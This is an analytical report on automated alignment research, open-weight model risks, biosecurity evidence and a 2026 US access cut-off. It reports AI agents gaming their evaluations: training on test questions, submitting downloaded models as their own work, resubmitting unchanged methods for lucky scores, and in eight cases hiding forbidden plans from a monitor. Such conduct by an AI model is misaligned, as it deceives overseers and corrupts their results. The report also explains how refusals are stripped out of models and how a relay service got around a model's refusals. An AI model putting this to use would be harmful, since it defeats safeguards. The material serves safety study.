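The most detailed evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repair ten faults in small open-weight models.

| Fault | What the model does wrong | Model repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer to agree with the user | Qwen3.5-2B |
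| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or tool output | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it does not need | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
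| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal instead of pursuing the goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealed uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

For each fault, four agents first read the research literature and wrote a shared survey. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and submitted its code to a monitor. The monitor, a separate instance of Claude, rejected any method that used test data or copied the behavior of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it to a leaderboard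 that all five agents could read. Because each agent wrote its paper before seeing a score, it could not invent a better explanation afterward.

A method's score is based on how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closes. If a model answers honestly 40% of the time and training raises that to 70%, the method has closed half the gap. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the results, which is calculated by multiplying them together and taking a root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third has an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not ignore a difficult test.

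For all ten faults, the leading method beat the untrained model on another test the agents never saw. The methods also did better in almost every comparison on Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents awkward situations and leads the model being tested through them. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault.

Anthropic also claims in its summary that the fixes did not degrade the models' general abilities. But the paper's appendix shows that scores on a test of following precise instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The methods still passed the ability check because its samples were too small to reliably detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 points. Many developers would hesitate to ship a safety fix that made a model worse at following instructions.

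### Twenty-eight researchers with one attempt each

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people with at least a year of technical safety work and a published paper on one of the faults. Each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

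Anthropic does not call this a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. The agents also tried roughly 150 methods and kept the best, which inflates the winning score. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it really was. The scoring also put untested ideas at a disadvantage, since a method that failed to improve even one test got zero overall. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero.

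Anthropic's most striking figures are for deception, where the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap, averaged over several runs, and six people's proposals closed 20% on average. But Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at only 20%, which implies that this proposal closed about 65% to 70% of the gap.

The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, and the researchers earned $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours cost $960, less than the $1,200 that one researcher could earn for spending eight hours on one idea. Thirty runs that started from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

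### Research without a leaderboard

The same Claude model did badly when there was no score to raise. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used it to power agents that tried to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. One, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the characters, or personas, that a language model can adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from a model's training data.

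The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, before it had tried its other ideas. It abandoned the main result it was aiming for after an early test failed, and it finished with almost two-thirds of its $3,000 budget for model fees unspent. The agent consulted an AI reviewer, which raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agent added caveats instead of rethinking the study. The original authors scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

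The agents handled the engineering well, although most of the researchers who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The personas agent also produced a small alignment result. Training a model to write in a misaligned style did not make it misbehave more widely, though training on harmful advice can. The experiment cannot give a failure rate, because it covered only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But GPT-5.6 Sol, given one of the same questions in OpenAI's own agent framework, failed in much the same way.

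The leaderboard probably explains much of the contrast. In Anthropic's experiment, an agent with a bad idea found out within an hour or two and could copy another agent's better one. Open questions offer no such feedback, and AI reviewers are a poor substitute so far. *MLReplicate* (2026) compared automated and human ratings of machine-written papers and found a correlation of only 0.29, which was not statistically significant.

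*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research becomes dangerous on questions where people may not notice its mistakes. A bad paper that reviewers reject does little harm, but a false assurance that a model is safe could lead a company to release a dangerous one. Laboratories already miss serious problems. After cybersecurity incidents involving its own models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment that severe.

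### Open-weight models as the researcher

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the August experiment with an open-weight model in place of Claude, although Anthropic released the code that runs the agents. The closest evidence is *PostTrainBench*, in which agents train a small model to score better. That is nearly the same job as repairing a fault, except that the score measures ability. *TrainExplorer* (2026) collects results for open and closed agents on this test, as a weighted average over seven tasks. The developers' own tuned versions of the same small models score 51.1.

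| Model doing the research | Agent framework | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | TrainExplorer | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (closed) | Codex | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | Claude Code | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | Claude Code | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | Claude Code | 31.7 |

In the same framework, two open models came within about a point of the Claude model that Anthropic used for its alignment experiment. GLM-5.2's first place is weaker evidence because the model had a framework designed for this kind of task and GPT-5.6 Sol did not.

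Open models' inconsistency should also matter less in this kind of work, because an agent that tries 150 methods and keeps one can tolerate many failures. Li and colleagues found that the strongest and weakest of seven models differed by 0.237 in average score on research tasks, but by only 0.122 in their best score from three attempts.

Open models may lag further behind closed ones when the method is not obvious. The fairly small open models in *NIBench* did so when they had to choose their own analysis protocol. On the 25 biomedical study tasks in *BioStudyBench* (2026), the much larger GLM-5.3 passed 81%, compared with 95% for GPT-6 Astra and 93% for Claude Opus 5.5. It still did better than the weakest of the four closed models.

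Many university groups could afford to repeat Anthropic's experiment. If each of 150 methods needed an hour of processor time for training and testing, at $3 an hour, that would add $450 to the $960 in model fees, for a total of about $1,400 per fault. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GLM-5.2 cost 37% as much per task as Claude Opus 4.7. If that ratio held here, the model fees would fall to about $350 and the total to $800. Covering all ten faults would cost roughly $14,000, or $8,000 with GLM-5.2. An earlier Anthropic experiment by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, described in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of agent work, according to Import AI (2026).

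An outsider also does not need to download the AI researcher, since hosting companies rent out GLM-5.2 and anyone can buy access to Claude Opus 4.8. Downloading would matter if a provider suspended the model halfway through a study or refused the work, as happened to Hugging Face. For example, a closed model's safeguards might block work on repairing a model's response to jailbreaks, because it involves handling many harmful requests.

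An outsider does need a good setup around the model. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey, the agents closed about nine points less of the sycophancy gap. Without the forum where agents shared results, they closed about six points less. Cutting off the internet made no detectable difference. Chen and colleagues ran each variation only once, so these figures are rough, but they suggest that an outsider could get much of the benefit from the released code.

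### Open-weight models as the subject

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A closed service normally returns only the finished text, but someone with the model's weights can read the activations, change them while the model runs, and see how that affects its behavior.

A well-known example is editing a model's activations to change how often it refuses requests. Researchers record the activations on requests the model refuses and on requests it answers. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, r, associated with refusing. After scaling r to length one, researchers can remove it from any activation h by subtracting (h·r)r, the part of h that points along r. If h is (3, 4) and r is (1, 0), the edited activation is (0, 4). A model edited this way in its internal layers refuses far less often. Adding r to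 the activations instead makes it refuse more.

Anthropic's agents combined this kind of editing with safety training to make a model resist jailbreaks. To reduce sycophancy, they pushed activations away from flattering patterns while the model wrote sample answers, then trained the model on those answers.

Others use the technique to strip out safeguards. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper described a search of Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated" (a common name for models with their refusals removed) that found about 7,000 models. Casper still thinks it is hard to overstate how much open models benefit safety research.

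Researchers who have a model's weights can also retrain it. They can deliberately train a fault into the model, remove it, and examine what changed inside. Some closed providers let customers adapt a model, but the provider decides which changes to allow and keeps the result. A stored copy of the weights also stays the same, so another group can repeat an experiment years later. They cannot repeat the model's original training, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) acknowledges.

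Much recent safety work relied on these freedoms. The August study retrained five families of open models. Wen and colleagues used two of Alibaba's Qwen models, and the personas agent experimented on Qwen and Llama models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the 2025 release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. It describes work that filters dangerous subjects out of training data and tests whether a model can relearn them. Anthropic also needed the weights to find that GLM-5.3 loses its refusals after a small edit.

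Laboratories also benefit from this arrangement. Anthropic could have run all its experiments on its own models, but small open models take less computing power to retrain, and anyone with a suitable processor can check the results obtained with them.

### From small models to the frontier

Outsiders can usefully keep pace only if what they learn from open models also holds for the closed models that worry them most. The August methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had practiced on. The largest practice model had 7 billion parameters, so the methods worked on models of at most about 33 billion, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.2. In a further experiment, 12 agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and improved all ten behaviors together.

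The experiment by Wen and colleagues had more mixed results. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 means that the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means that it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. The agents reached 0.97, against 0.23 for human researchers. On new data, the same method scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, still twice the human result. Since the method lost about half its benefit on coding, it might lose more on a new kind of model.

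Anthropic has also tried automated alignment on a frontier model. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its safety training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The best attempt used only about 2,400 training examples. This is good evidence that the procedure works on a large model, but weaker evidence that outsiders' findings transfer, because the agent searched for new training data on the large model instead of reusing a method from a small one. No outsider could have run the experiment, since only Anthropic had the early version.

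Some faults may not occur in small models. Chen and colleagues expect the harder faults to appear during work that lasts for days, such as the long agent runs that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A model with 2 billion parameters cannot sustain that kind of work, so a researcher who wants to study it needs a model like GLM-5.3. An open release helps safety researchers a great deal here, because the best open model is only months behind the closed ones. But retraining a model of that size takes far more computing power than most universities have, and smaller states face the same shortage.

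### Access without a public release

Laboratories could instead let outside researchers study closed models. Anthropic does some of this through its Fellows Program, which brings researchers in for a limited time. The August study, the experiment by Wen and colleagues, and *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) all came partly from that program. *A3* describes an agent that repairs faults such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help, and the agent's code is public.

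A fellow can work on models that outsiders otherwise can't access, such as the early version of Opus 4.8. But the laboratory picks the fellows and can steer them away from embarrassing questions. A laboratory can also limit what independent visitors examine. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but asked them to look at only one week of events. Researchers don't need a laboratory's permission to study an open model.

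The vetted-access programs for security professionals could be a template, but a program for alignment researchers would have to let them do different things, such as read a model's activations or retrain an early version of it. Each of these adds a way for the weights to leak, so laboratories would probably admit few people.

Casper describes a possible compromise for staged releases, in which a developer publishes most of a model's layers and keeps the rest on its own servers. Researchers could then examine the public layers, while the developer could still cut off anyone who misused the full model. Casper warns that making such a split secure, efficient and competitive is still unsolved.

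### The same agents speed up capability research

The main objection is that outsiders would not use open agents only for safety. An agent that can train deception out of a model can use the same procedure to train a model to write better code. Capability research also gets clearer feedback, because tests can show whether a program works, but no test covers every way a model might deceive. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because its feedback is harder to obtain.

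Automated capability research improved quickly in 2026. When *PostTrainBench* came out in March, the best agent scored 23.2%. By November, *TrainExplorer* had reached 39.0% with an open model. Untrained models score 7.5% and the developers' own versions score 51.1%, so the share of that gap closed by the best agents doubled from 36% to 72%. Some of the gain came from better models and some from better frameworks.

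*TrainExplorer*'s framework draws on a library of more than 300 papers to list possible strategies, then changes one part of the training at a time to isolate the effect of each change. Its agents switched to a different strategy in 37.5% of cases, compared with 9.5% for GLM-5.2 in Claude Code. The same approach could help alignment agents try more varied strategies. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the attempts to fix sycophancy used variations of one published technique.

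An agent equally good at capability and alignment research could still widen the gap between the two fields. Suppose, for illustration, that tests can score 80% of capability research but only 30% of alignment research, and that agents do the scorable part ten times as fast. Capability research would then take 28% of its former time (20% + 8%) and run about 3.6 times as fast, while alignment research would take 73% (70% + 3%) and run about 1.4 times as fast. Nobody knows the true shares, but tests can probably score more of capability research than of alignment research.

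Published work so far also leans toward capability. *TrainExplorer* compares three specialized frameworks that run on open GLM models and were built to raise capability scores. No one seems to have published an alignment equivalent that uses an open-weight agent. This may be due more to timing than intent, since Anthropic published its code only in August.

A reckless user might do no safety work. None of the seven tasks in *PostTrainBench* checks for deception, sycophancy or willingness to help with crimes, so an agent could raise a model's score while weakening its safety training, without anyone noticing. The agents also need monitoring because they sometimes cheat. Those in *PostTrainBench* sometimes trained on the test questions, or downloaded a finished model and submitted it as their own work. Anthropic confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, even though the agents knew that a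 monitor would read their code. Most of the 39 resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and eight tried to hide a forbidden plan from the monitor. Someone who downloads an open model can run it without a monitor.

Supporters of open release can fairly answer part of this by pointing out that closed providers do not refuse to help with ordinary capability research. Their models did such research throughout *PostTrainBench*, so a reckless company can already rent a capable agent, and the leading laboratories have their own. Withholding open agents would therefore do little to slow capability research at the frontier, and it would make independent safety researchers depend on the companies they want to check.

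The reply is weaker for developers just behind the frontier. An open agent lets them improve a model on their own machines, where no provider can see a dangerous experiment and stop it. If that helps them catch up, the leaders may also feel less able to delay a release for safety work. One person with a single processor and a careless agent will mostly produce a bad small model. The danger comes from the far smaller number of organizations with thousands of processors and no safety staff.

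Outsiders can write better tests and so change which research the agents speed up. The August agents could repair deception because researchers had published several ways to measure it. When the agents practiced on only one test, the fix did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues propose a tool that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test for it. Safety researchers outside the laboratories could build such tests with the models they already have, and any laboratory could then set its own agents to work on the fault.

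## Biology: where defense is slower than research

Automation helps security and alignment research most where people can check results quickly and copy them for free. Biology rarely allows either. Laboratory results take days or weeks to check, and someone has to test, make and install the drugs, vaccines or building air systems that protect against a new disease. Biology is also the field closest to what Bostrom calls "easy mass destruction", because some pathogens spread by themselves. So far there is little direct evidence that AI models help people cause such harm, but the best experiment used models that are now more than a year old.

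### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received safety training but no instruction in the work itself, and the models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biology requests.

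Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%), so AI made no detectable difference to the main result. At growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. People with AI tended to get further through each task before they failed. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

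The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but hardly anyone succeeded in either group. With so few successes, the trial would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time, and a tripling 73% of the time. The result is better evidence against a very large effect than against a modest one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, was one of two funders. It had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure in advance, which leaves little room for bias in the companies' favor.

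Participants' habits may explain why the models helped so little. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because laboratory technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models also often made mistakes on one design task that novices could not spot.

In computer-based tests, by contrast, novices with AI answered about 17% of questions correctly, compared with 5% for novices with only the internet (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). These tests cover only the part of the work that is done on a computer.

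A laboratory trial with 2026 models might give a different result, but nobody seems to have published one. CAISI rated GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, as similar in overall ability to a closed model from December 2025, so it is probably stronger than anything participants in the earlier trial used. Hong and colleagues add that newer specialized tools make fewer design mistakes and that people are getting better at using AI. But the earlier trial supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, and better models would do little to help with that.

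### Working scientists and the models that answer them

Working scientists may be a greater concern than novices. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that all of these people were working scientists, and that Anthropic could not "assert that they intended harm". The same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in one 30-day period. Hong and colleagues' trial is a poor guide to what scientists gain from AI, since they can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers.

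*Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* (Singh, 2026) describes a grant application, linked to a military research institute, for work on making a virus spread more easily. Anthropic's filter blocked it in May. The users had reached Claude through a relay service that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. When Claude refused a request, the service automatically sent it to other models with looser safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities. In another case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's filters kept the researcher away from its strongest models, but the weaker ones were still useful enough to keep using.

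Singh does not name the models that the relay service fell back on, or say whether their weights were public. Either way, a refusal matters less once an equally good open model will answer. Anthropic also found these cases by monitoring how people used Claude, and CBS News points out that such monitoring is harder when people run a model on their own hardware.

Test results differ on how often GLM-5.2 refuses biology requests. The Next Web reports that the model refused none of SaferAI's dual-use tasks, which have both helpful and harmful applications. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested, but much more often, and in more detail, than the American ones. The difference may come from how the testers phrased their requests. In CAISI's cyber tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly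 malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when the task looked like technical work.

CAISI scored the biology answers for detail, not accuracy, so its results show what the model will attempt to answer but not whether the answers would work. The results are a minimum for what it will attempt, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the refusals.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

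Refusal training teaches a model to withhold what it knows, but a developer can instead remove the relevant text before training so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* on models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list compiled from papers on risky biology, which removed about 8% of the main training text. In a milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last phase of training and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

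The researchers then tested the models with questions that were related to biological weapons but not themselves dangerous. In the harder format, where a model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge did not measurably decline. The researchers also retrained the models on biology papers, as an attacker might. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps of such retraining, but the filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps.

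Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get than the computing, because the harmless biology material they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it reads while it works. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a paper's abstract, it answered questions about the contents well. They argue that a person who can find the paper could read it without the model. That argument is reasonable for a single fact, but less so for a research-automating model that can read hundreds of papers and plan from them. Another safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful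 text, helped with this, but no defense they tested survived an attack that combined retraining with supplied documents.

Casper and colleagues conclude from this and similar studies that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics or for behavior such as toxic language. They also question whether filtering can work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge. Filtering is therefore a more promising safeguard for biology than for the software skills that open models already have.

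Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, have since tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models were worse at predicting how viral proteins behave and about as good at everything else, and the effect grew with model size. But retraining even the largest model to restore the lost ability cost about $80. The sequences came from a public database, so scarce data would be less of an obstacle to retraining than O'Brien and colleagues hope it is for text models. Filtering also hinders defenders, since vaccine designers want to know how a mutation will change a viral protein.

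In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained a model against the unwanted knowledge throughout its initial training, using ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in. At 1 billion parameters, the model needed more than 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one protected only by filtering its training data. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, a $100 attack would cost more than $2,000, which is still affordable, though the attacker might struggle to find enough suitable text. GLM-5.2 has more than 700 times as many parameters as Glarou and Jaggi's model, and nobody knows whether the factor would hold at that size.

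*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could give the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. The developer could train the missing knowledge back in at fairly low cost, but doing so would be expensive for an attacker. The same plan could work for open release if the developer published the filtered weights and kept the full version on its own servers.

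### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the most dangerous version a capable attacker could produce. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with skilled staff and at least a million dollars for computing. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its abilities. Then they gave it a web browser and trained it further on biology.

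The retrained model scored slightly higher than OpenAI's closed o3 on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model had not reached "High" capability, the level at which it would give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Other open models were already about as good on most tests, so OpenAI judged that releasing it would add little risk.

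Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models, so the comparison probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, and a better-equipped attacker might have got better results from the model. OpenAI was evaluating its own model, although the nonprofit SecureBio ran some of the tests and found the retrained model comparable to o3.

The test also suggested that weak filtering may have little effect. OpenAI had cut several sets of biology data in gpt-oss's training by about half, and the model still did as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The result probably differs from that of *Deep Ignorance* because the two teams removed different amounts of text, and half of the material may be enough to learn from.

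A result from August 2025 may not hold for later models. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating its closed ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology, as a precaution. In AISI's cyber tests, open models of that period trailed closed ones by six to ten months. If biology followed the same pattern, open models reached ChatGPT Agent's level between January and May 2026. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each adding little, could together bring open models to a dangerous level, so developers should also consider the total risk. There seems to be no published test of this kind for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reports that Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2 and that the White House's voluntary reviews of advanced models left out open ones.

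### Which steps of defense get faster

Automated research can speed up every major defense against a new disease, but the time it saves varies greatly.

**Detecting outbreaks by sequencing.** Sequencing machines can read all the genetic material in sewage or a nasal swab, so a laboratory can notice a virus that nobody thought to test for. Automated research speeds up the analysis, which involves finding a few unfamiliar fragments among a huge number of ordinary ones, but it does not collect, transport or sequence the samples. If cases double every four days, and a laboratory needs six days to collect and sequence a sample and two to analyze it, then with instant analysis the laboratory would detect the outbreak two days earlier, when about 29% fewer people had caught the disease. Open models are useful because a public health laboratory could run them on its own machines to analyze patients'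 samples.

**Vaccines.** Moderna's Covid vaccine shows how little of the time goes into design.

| Step in 2020 | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine from the virus's published sequence | January 11–13 | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | January 13–March 16 | 63 |
| Trials in people | March 16–November 30 | 259 |
| US emergency review | November 30–December 18 | 18 |

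A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two of 342 days. AI could also help plan trials and find problems in manufacturing, but it cannot make the immune system respond sooner. In the final trial, researchers gave 30,000 people either the vaccine or a placebo, then had to wait until enough of them caught Covid to compare the groups. Production and distribution followed authorization, and at the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a first dose.

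A broad-spectrum vaccine, which would protect against a whole family of viruses, could go through much of this process before an outbreak. Automated vaccine research would be most valuable here, because the slow trials would not have to happen during an emergency. But researchers have sought a universal flu vaccine for decades, and models can only propose better candidates for the same trials.

**Antiviral drugs.** Pfizer based its Covid drug Paxlovid on earlier work against the SARS virus of 2003. Chemists first made the new compound in July 2020, and American regulators authorized it about 17 months later, in December 2021. Automated research can shorten the search for compounds and predict which are likely to be toxic, but most drugs that enter human trials fail, and regulators need evidence from patients. Companies could test broad-spectrum drugs for safety and store them in advance,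 but they could not fully test whether the drugs work against a disease that does not exist yet.

Filters remove infectious particles from indoor air, and far-UVC lamps kill germs with ultraviolet light that barely penetrates the skin. Both work without anyone identifying the pathogen. If ventilation replaces a room's air twice an hour and new equipment adds the equivalent of six more replacements an hour, the concentration of infectious particles falls to 2/8, or a quarter, of its previous level. In the standard model of airborne infection, a person's chance of infection is 1 − e^(−D), where D is the dose inhaled. A 40% chance corresponds to a D of 0.51, and a quarter of that dose gives a 12% chance, which is 70% lower.

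If half of all infections happened in rooms with these filters and lamps, each infected person would infect 35% fewer others. A disease that would otherwise spread to 1.5 people per case would spread to just under one and die out. One that would otherwise spread to three would still spread to almost two, so stopping it would require the equipment in far more rooms. Automated research can help design cheaper lamps and model how air moves. It cannot replace long-term studies of how the lamps, and the ozone they produce, affect people's health, including their eyes, and people still have to install the equipment in each room.

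**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Of these biological defenses, screening is most like software security. In 2025, a team led by Microsoft reported that AI could redesign known toxins so that some screening programs missed them. The makers of those programs fixed most of the problem within months.

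The slow step is getting every DNA synthesis company to screen its orders. By a common estimate, members of the main voluntary screening group account for about 80% of the market. If their software caught 90% of dangerous orders and buyers chose companies at random, screening would stop 72% of those orders. Improving the software to catch 99% would raise this to 79%, while extending the existing software to every company would raise it to 90%. Real attackers would look for companies that do not screen, so universal coverage is even more important.

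### What the timing means for open release

In software, defenders can use the four to seven months between the release of a closed model and a comparable open one to repair flaws. A vaccine that took as long as Moderna's would arrive four to seven months after the open model, even if work began the day the closed one came out. In practice, vaccine developers could not start then, because they would not know which pathogen someone might make with the model. The lag therefore gives little protection unless defenses that work against many pathogens are already in place.

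Evidence about the danger also arrives late. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. If researchers began such a trial on the day a closed model came out, an open model of similar ability might be available before they published. For the results to inform a decision about open release, developers would have to pay for trials while the closed model was still in testing.

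The weak results from 2025 are a reason not to treat every open model as a biological threat, but they do not justify publishing much stronger models without checking, because release is permanent. A sensible policy would be to publish models with the riskiest biology filtered out, after a worst-case test like OpenAI's, and to give the full versions to vetted laboratories. Programmers and mathematicians would lose little, but virologists at poorer institutions might need the missing knowledge to study local diseases, and approval for the full versions could be slow or depend on a foreign government.

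Like vetted access, this policy protects far less once another company publishes an equally strong model without filtering. Cleaner air and DNA screening would still help, because they work no matter which model an attacker uses. DNA screening could expand sooner, since it needs rules for a limited number of companies, while cleaner air needs equipment in millions of buildings.

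## Apertus and the June 2026 access cut-off: open models for smaller states

A foreign government can cut off access to a closed model without notice. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its two strongest models, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. Four days later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. European politicians renewed their calls for AI that no other country controls. How much an open model helps a state without a frontier laboratory depends on whether it wants defenses that nobody can switch off, a model adapted to its own needs, or a place among the leaders in AI.

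### The order and its reversal

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few vetted security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for Americans too. Its older models kept working.

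Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a finding by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested weaker models, and all of them, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the finding down, but if it is right, the order withheld only what foreigners could get by downloading an open model.

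On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on July 1, after Anthropic trained a new filter and promised to work with the government on standards for future models. Foreign partners waited longer for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was still arranging their access with the government on June 30.

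The European Union had to negotiate with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those cut off. A European Commission spokesman said such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Euronews (2026).

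Most users lost little from the cut-off. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026), a guest commentary, points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available and that few jobs in the European economy needed Anthropic's best model. Anyone who lost Fable 5 could switch to GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, both probably better than GLM-5.2 at most work.

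GLM-5.2 was a useful fallback in case the cut-off widened. Z.ai gave it to subscribers on June 13 and published the weights on June 16 (Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*). By the next day, nine hosting companies were renting it out. Z.ai must have trained the model before the order, so the timing was probably a coincidence. Z.ai promises "no regional limits, technical access without borders" in the model card, which SemiAnalysis quotes.

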